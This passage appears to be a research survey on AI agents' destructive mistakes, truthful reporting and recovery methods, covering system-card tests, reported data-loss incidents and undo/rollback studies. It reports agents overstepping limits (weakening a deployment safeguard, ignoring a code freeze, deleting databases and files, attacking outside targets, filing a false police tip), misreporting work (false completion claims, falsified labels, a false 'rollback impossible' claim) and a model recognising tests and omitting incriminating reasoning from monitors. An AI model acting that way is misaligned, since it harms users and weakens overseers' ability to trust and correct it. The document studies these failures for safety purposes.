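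These results are fairly good evidence that Astra stops more often, because OpenAI created both tests after it finished training the model. They don't show whether it stops at the right moments. Every barrier in the tests is one the agent should respect, so an agent that stopped at any obstacle would get a perfect score. In real work, an agent should try again after some errors, such as when a request never reached the payment service. A fuller test would include both kinds of case and count unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

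OpenAI has also built tasks in which the request is clear and no rule requires approval, but an agent may still ask for permission. It built them to study whether a monitor could detect this behaviour from the model's reasoning, not to measure how often agents stop unnecessarily.

Experimenters tested dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which use Astra, by changing the environment partway through a task in 49 simulated episodes, for instance by withdrawing a permission. The agents adapted correctly in 45 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly. In the other four episodes, the limits of the task were somewhat ambiguous.

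Agents did worse when they had to infer the limits over a series of tasks. Monitors flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of seven-task series and 19.7% of twelve-task series. None of the violations was severe. If each task carried the same risk, the twelve-task figure would be about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as the history gets longer, although OpenAI doesn't report how many series it ran.

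An agent may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra often asked the user to approve certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Users do not always state clear limits. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

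Even with the full record, it can be debatable when an agent should stop. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and attempted the deployment. The user had asked for the deployment but had not given permission to weaken the safeguard, and a monitor flagged the action as serious. Stopping to ask would have required one message from the user.

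### Reporting what happened

The same system card includes two tests of truthful reporting. One uses coding tasks selected to elicit false statements in the agent's final message, such as claims to have completed or checked work. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. In the other test, the agent needs to search for information but its search tool is unavailable, and the agent fails if its final message doesn't mention this. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's in the original results.

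Later that month, after slightly updating its tests, OpenAI reported failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra on the broken-search test, a ratio of nearly 50. Astra failed less often than Sol in both versions, but the size of the improvement depends on details of the method. The tests also leave out the standard instructions that discourage such deception in OpenAI's products.

Both tests concern work that the agent did not do, so neither shows whether an agent that has deleted someone's file will admit it. SecondChance comes closer because it measures whether agents tell customers about a mistake, which GPT-6.1 Sol did far more often than other models.

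The system cards' evidence on whether agents admit damage consists mainly of individual cases. OpenAI recorded one while monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected. The admission told the user where to look for damage but came too late to prevent any.

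In another case, Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. It found only after someone challenged the claim that its script had inserted the expected answer.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined what Astra did after making a false report. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld corrections.

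### Test scores and everyday work

Developers choose their own tests and may train on similar tasks, so their scores should be compared with behaviour in more ordinary work. OpenAI does this by taking recorded tasks from its employees' use of Codex, giving a new model the conversation up to a certain point and having it continue. Another model simulates the tools' replies. A monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

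GPT-5.5 scored far higher than GPT-5.4 on the reversion test, which requires an agent to tell its own work from the user's. Yet in the simulated work, OpenAI found more cases in which GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own. The new training may have helped mainly when a user asked for a reversion, and not when the agent had to notice for itself that it was editing someone else's work. Serious misbehaviour was equally rare in both models, at 0.01%.

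In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but in simulated coding work it took seriously objectionable actions more often. OpenAI saw a similar increase in such actions when it monitored real use by its staff. Because the simulation and real use agree, the increase is one of the better-supported findings in the system cards.

GPT-6 Astra reversed the increase, with 34 monitor flags at level 3 or above over 54,218 matched tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The flags also cover other kinds of overreach, such as misusing passwords and disabling monitoring systems, so they do not show how often the models took destructive actions.

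Some of the fall might reflect misbehaviour that went undetected. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this simulation from the models' written reasoning, and it separately found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A deletion is usually visible from the command itself, but a false report can look like an honest mistake without the reasoning behind it.

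Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in more of the simulated tasks than Sol did (9.6% compared with 2.8%). Excluding tasks where either model did so hardly changed the result, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this only excludes cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed such awareness in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

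## Cases of data loss in real use

Developers test destructive actions in workspaces they can reset. Reports from real use show what happens when a reset isn't possible, including what the agent told the user and where the missing data was eventually recovered from.

### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was not to change the live system. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

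When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted what it had done but falsely told him that it could not undo the deletion. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that restored a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent at first, but he then ran the rollback against its advice and recovered the data, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. A later news report, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also found that the data was recoverable.

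SaaStr wrote that the agent "lied" and tried to conceal the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the agent's reported actions. The false claim about the rollback is weaker evidence of deceit, because a model with no information about the feature could have given the same answer. The claim delayed the recovery, and if Lemkin had accepted it, the data would have stayed lost even though it could be restored.

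Replit's rollback discarded every other change made after the checkpoint, including the user's edits and the conversation with the agent, which was the best record of what the agent had done.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the most direct account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion.

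During a routine task, an AI agent used by PocketOS found that some login credentials did not match. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized that this token allowed deletions. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, so a single request deleted both in about nine seconds.

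When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, quotes it as saying it had acted "on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch" when it should have asked first. The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. A deletion request normally leaves a trace in the host's logs, but the agent gave its reasons only afterwards, in answer to a question, so they are poor evidence of what it had recognized at the time.

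The outage lasted about 30 hours. Particle News reported that staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and email logs until Railway recovered the data from off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway then added a 48-hour delay before such deletions become final, and a way to undo them.

The deletion was an attempted repair, so it is an example of the harm that the damage formula counts as *h*. Tom's Hardware reports a similar case in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. While trying to undo an error, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

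### Files deleted through a directory junction

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that most of the work went well, but that one job involved rebuilding a testing environment. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had been explicitly told to change only a test copy.

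*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* describes an agent whose cleanup script deleted files from a live project. The script was clearing out a test environment that contained directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders stored elsewhere. It should have removed the junctions and left their targets alone, but it followed them and deleted what it found. The agent may have believed throughout that it was changing only the test copy, as instructed.

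The deletion ran at roughly 470 files a second, which left little time to intervene. A model can run a script that deletes thousands of files as a single action, so checking after every action would not have stopped the deletion partway.

The agent acknowledged the damage, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, took the headline from its admission. But the script had also damaged the project's git repository, and SC Media UK reported that the file history was unrecoverable. Git usually keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a script that deletes the project's files can delete the history too. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, likewise reported that the agent had deleted data that might have helped reverse the changes. Other developers criticized the lack of a remote copy.

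### A television series and a mistaken attribution

The next widely reported case probably did not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized the claim the same day. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and told Aftonbladet it knew nothing about AI being involved.

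The story soon reached English-language readers. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributed it to Aftonbladet's sources. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup under the headline, but repeated the original claim in the article.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit, with no AI involved. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reported TV4's denial that AI was responsible. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

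TV4 has an interest in how the story makes it look and has not published server logs. Still, a named executive describing the result of an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case does not belong in a count of agents' mistakes.

### A professor's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted files belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude had asked it to update page numbers in some documents. It erased his syllabus for the current term and a year of constitutional law lecture notes.

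Baude was at lunch when Claude deleted his lectures, according to his post on X, which Карпенко (2026) quotes in Russian translation in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*. Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that he came back to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, so the admission seems to have been unprompted. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* includes the line "You're right to be angry", which reads like a later reply to a complaint.

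Baude recovered all the files from Dropbox's version history, which Cross says Claude could not access. An ordinary synchronized copy would not have been enough, because Dropbox syncs deletions as well as edits. Baude lost some time, and he published the story as a warning to other users.

### A false tip to the police

Some mistakes can't be corrected by restoring data. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police system marked the tip as spam, which probably limited the harm.

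Restoring a server cannot retract a false tip that the police may already have read. The only remedy is to tell them that it is false, which becomes less useful with time because they may already have followed it up. Anthropic detected and reported the submission after about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

People soon notice a missing database because it stops the business, but a false tip can stay hidden unless the agent discloses it or someone reviews the records, because it causes no problem for the user who gave the agent its task.

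### Knowing about the damage and repairing it

The source of the recovered data is known for three deletions by agents. Lemkin used Replit's rollback, Railway used its disaster backups and Baude used Dropbox. The agents could describe their mistakes, sometimes in detail, but none of the recovered data came from their own repair work.

Two of these admissions came only in answer to a question. Claude's message to Baude would more readily count as error awareness in a benchmark than the answer Crane obtained, since Crane had already found the damage. Neither admission reduced the immediate loss. A quick, truthful admission still helps, because backups and version histories often expire.

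Even an agent that quickly notices a mistaken deletion can be too late to save the files. The CyberSec Guru describes a Claude Code agent that ran a deletion script in the background for four minutes. The agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to kill the process. By then the computer had signaled to its solid-state drive that the deleted blocks were free, and the drive had erased them. Recovery programs could list the file names, but the contents were all zeros.

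By contrast, a user who writes as spikelab, rather than the agent, noticed that git had stopped tracking 876 files containing 181,122 lines. Claude then searched the commit history and helped find the change responsible. It could still help repair its mistake because the files were on the disk and the history was intact. In these cases, recovery depended more on whether a good copy survived than on how quickly the agent noticed the mistake.

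The surviving copies were mostly ones the agent could not reach. PocketOS had backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and the stock-options project had its history in the folder tree that the script was clearing, so both were lost along with the originals. Railway's off-site copies and Dropbox's old versions survived because the agents' commands did not affect them.

That separation has a drawback. An agent that cannot delete a backup often cannot restore from it either, so a person has to do the repair. The recovery rate *r* in the damage formula then understates how much eventually comes back, because it counts only what the agent undoes itself. If other people later restore a share *b* of the lasting damage, the permanent loss is

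*D* × (1 − *b*).

PocketOS got nearly all its data back, but it had been offline for 30 hours over a weekend, which also affected its customers. The formula for permanent loss does not include this kind of harm.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

These cases do not show that agents rarely repair their own deletions, because a deletion that an agent reverses within seconds seldom becomes news. Suppose one agent wrongly deletes 1,000 users' folders and restores 990 of them, while another deletes ten users' folders and restores none. Newspapers could report ten losses for each agent, although the first has a recovery rate of 99% and the second 0%.

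The number of reported incidents also depends on how much people use agents and how often they publish what happened. If *q* is the share of lasting errors that someone reports, then

reported incidents = *q* × *D*.

If people give agents three times as much work and the agents make half as many mistakes per action, *D* rises by 50%, assuming recovery stays the same. Reports would also rise by 50%, even though the agents had improved. Growing public interest could raise *q* and increase reports further.

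*q* probably varies between errors. An erased database is easy to notice and gives its owner a reason to complain, but nobody may ever notice that roaming was left on for the wrong phone line. News reports therefore overrepresent large deletions and are poor evidence about silent errors, which agents in the checkpoint experiments rarely corrected without help. They also overrepresent people with an audience, such as a technology investor or a law professor.

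Most of these cases involve Claude, but that does not show that Claude is more likely to delete data than other models. A model that people use more for programming, or that journalists already follow, would appear more often even if its error rate were the same.

Many articles can also rest on one person's account. SC Media UK drew on TechRadar for its report of 48,000 deleted files, and both described an incident that a single developer had reported. The AI Incident Database groups five reports under its Replit entry so that the incident is counted once, but the entry still lacks unpublished evidence such as the company's full logs.

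Outlets introduce errors as they retell a story. Prada's article about the television series says that the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's code, but it deleted the database. Mallett says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day Railway told Crane it had recovered the data.

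Users can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing uncommitted changes, but kept investigating and found that the developer's own tool was resetting the folder each time it checked for updates. A mistaken accusation can stay on record if the user restores the files without looking for the cause.

### Figures with a denominator

To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many actions went well. For ordinary use, Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls comes closest to providing this. Claude classed 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, as irreversible, so agents regularly do things they can't take back, but most of those actions were presumably what the user wanted. Anthropic's figure can't be used to tell whether one in 1,000 of them was a mistake, which would mean eight irreversible mistakes in the sample, or one in 100, which would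 mean 80.

Actions are also hard to classify from the tool call alone. A model without information about Railway's off-site backups would classify the deletion of PocketOS's volume as irreversible. A script that clears a test folder would be classified as harmless if the model had no information about the junctions. The 0.8% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what people were unable to reverse.

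In OpenAI's simulated employee tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks. This rate doesn't measure how often real users lost data or got it back, because the tasks were simulated and the flags were not limited to deletions.

Companies that store data are better placed to measure how often agents delete it by mistake. A host such as Railway could count the deletions that agents request and the share that customers later ask it to reverse. The host would also need to know what the agent had been asked to do, because some customers would want to reverse deletions they had ordered themselves. It would still miss customers who restored their own copies or never noticed the loss.

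## Trials of recovery training and undo tools

Training can help an agent repair its mistakes, as can an environment designed to make repair easier. Researchers have tried both approaches.

### Training desktop agents to repair mistakes

Desktop agents learn mostly from recordings of successful tasks, so they get little practice at correcting mistakes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues, who built OS-RecoveryEval, introduced ReRail, a method that gives agents this practice. It joins short desktop tasks into longer ones, in which the agent must get a value from an earlier application that the user would normally give in the request. A mistake in one application can then spread to the next, as it did in the subscription memo. For each long task, ReRail stores the correct result of every step and a program that checks the final outcome.

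Six agents attempt these tasks, and ReRail compares each failed run with the stored results to find the first mistake. It then restores the computer to several points between 0 and 25 steps after that mistake and has the model in training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attempt a repair. The first hint gives only the step where the mistake happened. If that isn't enough, the next hint explains the mistake, and the last one names the affected records. If Qwen still fails, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, attempts the repair.

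ReRail keeps the first repair that passes the final check and removes the hints before training. In each finished example, the agent sees only the flawed history and goes back to the source of the mistake unprompted. The method produced 8,577 examples, 78.4% of them from Qwen itself.

The table gives Qwen's recovery rate on its own earlier failures in OS-RecoveryEval, without hints.

| Steps after the mistake | Before training | After training |
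|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 9.7% |
| 15 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |
| All checkpoints | 0.35% | 10.33% |

Overall, recoveries rose from 2 to 59 in 571 checkpoints. The share of runs in which the agent noticed the mistake rose from 19.8% to 31.9%.

As a control, the researchers trained the same model on a similar amount of text from successful runs. Its clean-start success rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%, so extra training alone doesn't explain ReRail's gain in recovery. ReRail also raised clean-start success further, to 24.5%. An agent has to finish the whole task to count as having recovered, so some of the gain in recovery may come from greater general ability.

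Hu and colleagues again attribute the failures at 20 and 25 steps to lost screenshots. But the trained model's recovery rate was already falling by almost five points between checkpoints, and at that pace it would have been close to zero by step 20 anyway.

The trained model also recovered from 14.9% of Kimi-K3's mistakes, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3 itself. The difference is five checkpoints out of 175, all from runs that Kimi-K3 had failed, which puts Kimi-K3 at a disadvantage.

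### Training terminal agents on their own failures

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that type commands into a terminal. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt tasks and saved the computer's state after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from each saved state, told only that the attempt had failed. The researchers then trained Qwen to imitate about 6,000 of the successful repairs.

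The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. When Qwen failed a task, the system saved the failure and later had Qwen make 16 separate attempts to recover from it, rewarding those that passed the task's test. Qwen therefore practised on the kinds of mistakes it was currently making, which change during training.

| Training | Tasks completed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
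|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Imitating repairs | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery practice | 34.8% |

The agent given recovery practice completed about six more of the benchmark's 89 tasks than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference that could be due to chance. It also recovered more often from all five types of error the researchers examined, but for four of those types it still recovered from at most 32% of errors. The exception was misuse of terminal commands, which often produces an error message.

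As with ReRail, the training also improved abilities other than recovery. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with no environment to repair, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%.

In ReTerm's recovery exercises, the agent was always told at the start that its previous attempt had failed, so it got no practice at noticing failures itself. Both methods also evaluate a repair using the task's own checks. An agent trained this way is not penalized for leaving roaming on for the wrong phone line if the check covers only the right one.

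### What people want from a repair

A repair that passes a test may not be the one the user would have chosen. Suppose an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It could just delete the message, or it could delete it, check who still has access, repost the file in the right channel and tell the people affected.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of repair plans for *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* to learn which plans people prefer. An earlier questionnaire had identified eight qualities people cared about: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, preventing a repeat, avoiding new harm, communication and respect for the user's choices. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered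 more in sensitive settings such as mental health support.

Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs and agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values, though some of the plans may have been about equally good. Either way, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a repair that a particular user would not want.

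The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to rank plans as the participants had. They tested it on BackBench, 50 tasks that each begin after an agent has caused harm on a simulated computer. For each task, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted ten plans and carried out the one the small model ranked highest. Judges preferred its repairs to those of Sonnet 4.5 alone an estimated 67% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale.

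The gain was 75 points when GPT-4.1 ranked the plans using a written list of the eight qualities. Learning from the comparisons added 45 points to that. The study did not test an agent that carried out one of its ten plans at random, so some of the improvement may come just from writing a plan first.

BackBench also starts after the harm has been detected, so it measures how well agents clean up a known problem. The checkpoint experiments suggest that recovery often fails at some other step.

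### Deciding whether to step in

When an agent makes a mistake, a supervising person or program has to decide whether to intervene. Intervening too early interrupts an agent that would soon have fixed the error itself, but waiting too long lets the error spread. *When to Intervene?* introduced ReInBench and a predictor, ReCoF, that estimates which errors an agent will fix unaided.

ReCoF estimates the chance that an agent will recover from an error, based on the task and up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. It uses three predictors trained on past errors: one takes the text, one the screenshots and one both. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gives a separate verdict. ReCoF then combines these outputs, with weights that depend on the verdict and on which model the agent uses.

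The table compares ReCoF's accuracy with that of GLM-5.3-Flash alone and of always predicting recovery. The number of errors and the accuracy of always predicting recovery follow from the published percentages.

| Agent's model | Test errors | Always predict recovery | GLM-5.3-Flash alone | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 55.8% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |
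| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 77.1% |

ReCoF was clearly better than always predicting recovery, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was hardly better than asking a language model. Across the three models, it identified about 65 of the 94 errors that the agents never fixed. It would have interrupted the agents on about 30 of the 144 errors that they later fixed.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of wrong decision. Let *u* be the probability that an error stays unresolved, *W* the cost of waiting when the agent needed help, and *I* the cost of intervening when it did not. If intervention always works, the supervisor should intervene when

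*u* > *I* ÷ (*I* + *W*).

If waiting while an error remains would do as much harm as intervening needlessly, the supervisor should intervene when the error is more likely than not to remain. If waiting would do nine times as much harm, for example because a backup is about to expire, the supervisor should intervene whenever the chance exceeds 10%. The study did not weigh these harms or carry out any interventions, so it's unknown whether ReCoF would reduce damage in practice. ReCoF also needs something else to detect the error first.

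### Undoing a failed repair before trying again

An agent that has detected a problem may need several attempts to fix it, and each failed attempt can make the situation worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs faulty cloud services and undoes failed attempts.

STRATUS saves the state of the service, runs a repair plan of up to 20 commands and then calculates how serious the problem is:

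severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers. If severity is higher than before the plan, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. For example, if installing a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, the undo brings it back to 15. Undoing a plan requires every command to be reversible, so STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

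The researchers tested the system on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab.

| Setup | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| GPT-4o, retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| GPT-4o, retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, retries with undo | 3 (23.1%) | 3,558 seconds | $0.04 |

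With GPT-4o, undoing each failed attempt raised the number of problems STRATUS solved from three to nine and saved time and money. But the benchmark's own agent solved six problems with GPT-4o and no undo. The increase therefore shows how much STRATUS relies on undo, and other agents might gain less.

The severity formula counts only what the monitoring system reports. If a repair plan deleted customer records without triggering an alert, severity would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The guarantee that a failed plan leaves the system no worse also assumes that undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard for some application data and for interactions with outside systems.

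*AOI* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticizes STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. The rival system uses separate components to plan, inspect and make changes. STRATUS already separates these jobs partly, since its detection and diagnosis agents can't change anything.

### Choosing how far to go back

Rollback can erase good work. Suppose a programming agent fixes four bugs and then corrupts a settings file while working on the fifth. Restoring a snapshot from the start of the run would repair the settings file but bring back the four bugs. It would also erase any edits the user had made since the snapshot, as Replit's rollback did.

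Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tried to limit this loss by returning to the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. In the example, that is the checkpoint just after the fourth bug fix. A language model reviews the run at intervals, more often when the run seems to be going badly, and decides whether to roll back. The agent can request a rollback, but the request only triggers a review.

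The system also has to decide what the agent should remember after a rollback. If the agent found where a password file is kept and then created a folder, the file's location is still useful, but the folder no longer exists. The method keeps general facts about the environment and the reasons for the failure, and drops claims about the current state. It raised average success across three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The success rate measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much good work the agents lost in rollbacks.

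Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent choose which checkpoint to return to. Their system records the agent's history and files together before each decision, and after a rewind it gives the agent a note about the abandoned attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, they compared it with continuing from the current state, restarting with notes, and having another model block unsafe actions. AgentRewind completed the most tasks with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, blocking unsafe actions worked markedly worse than continuing from the current state.

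After every failed submission, the environment returned feedback identifying the unmet requirement. The agents therefore did not have to detect the error themselves, as they would with a silent error.

### Why a snapshot cannot recall an email

Restoring an agent's files from a snapshot removes the draft of a sent email and perhaps the record of sending it, but the recipient can still read the message because the snapshot does not cover their mail server. AgentRewind has the same limit because it restores only files in the agent's workspace.

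After a rewind, AgentRewind restores earlier results from a log instead of running the commands again, so it doesn't repeat actions that reached the outside world. By contrast, a security analysis of rollback in five other agent frameworks, cited by Wang and colleagues, demonstrated a double payment, unauthorized email forwarding and a way around a malware check.

The safest approach is to delay an email until the agent has finished the steps the email depends on. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this with transactions, which group several actions so that they succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails the traveller a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email, though some cancellations may cost money.

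The researchers tested several methods in a workflow that failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a broken tool. In each of 500 trials, the correct outcome was that no email went out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensating for completed actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email action mislabelled | 300 |

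Two other methods that held the email also sent none by mistake. In a separate set of 500 trials, all the methods sent every email that should have gone out. The failure rates depend on which reasons the researchers chose to test, 100 times each, so the rates don't predict how often agents would send wrong emails in ordinary work. The last row shows that the protection depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

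Holding actions mattered less for recovery in general. In simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, where 30% of tool calls had a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying did so in 16, and the other methods in at most two.

Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that Atomix can judge whether an action is right. If an agent enables roaming on the wrong line and then emails the customer a confirmation, no step fails, so Atomix keeps the change and sends the email. Developers can add a check that runs before the email goes out, but that check would have to catch the mistake. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen, because the second may fail after Atomix has released the first.

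### Better models and better undo tools

The damage formula can show how much each kind of improvement might help. The recovery rate *r* is the share of reversible mistakes that the agent finds, multiplied by the share of those that it repairs. Agent A from the earlier example makes 4 mistakes in 100 actions, 10% of those mistakes are irreversible, and its recovery rate is 45%. It would have this rate if it found half of its reversible mistakes and repaired 90% of the ones it found.

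| Change | Lasting errors per 100 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 |
| Perfect undo tools | 2.00 |
| Half as many mistakes | 1.19 |
| Finds 90% of mistakes | 1.08 |
| Finds 90% of mistakes and has perfect undo tools | 0.40 |

Perfect undo tools, meaning ones that make every mistake reversible and every repair succeed, help least here because the agent never tries to undo mistakes it hasn't found. If agent A instead found 90% of its mistakes but could repair only half of those, its recovery rate would still be 45%. Perfect undo tools would then cut lasting errors from 2.38 to 0.40, while finding every mistake would cut them only to 2.20.

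Real mistakes include both situations. GPT-5.5 repaired many of the phone-company errors in SecondChance when it had a plan, but almost none without one. Better detection and diagnosis would therefore probably help most with silent changes to records. After the reported deletions, a protected backup would have helped more.

Among these trials, only STRATUS allows a rough comparison of the benefits of a stronger model and an undo tool on the same problems. GPT-4o solved nine of the 13 problems with undo and three without it, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini solved three with undo. The stronger model and the undo tool therefore made about the same difference, and each helped more when combined with the other. Both models date from 2024, and a current model might need fewer retries and so gain less from undo.

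Better models can reduce both the number of mistakes and the share left uncorrected, as the newer Claude model did in ReInBench. Undo tools can help even when the agent hasn't noticed its mistake. With perfect undo tools, agent A leaves two errors per 100 actions, but a person who finds them later can reverse both. Without the tools, it leaves 2.38 errors, of which 0.4 can't be reversed by anyone.
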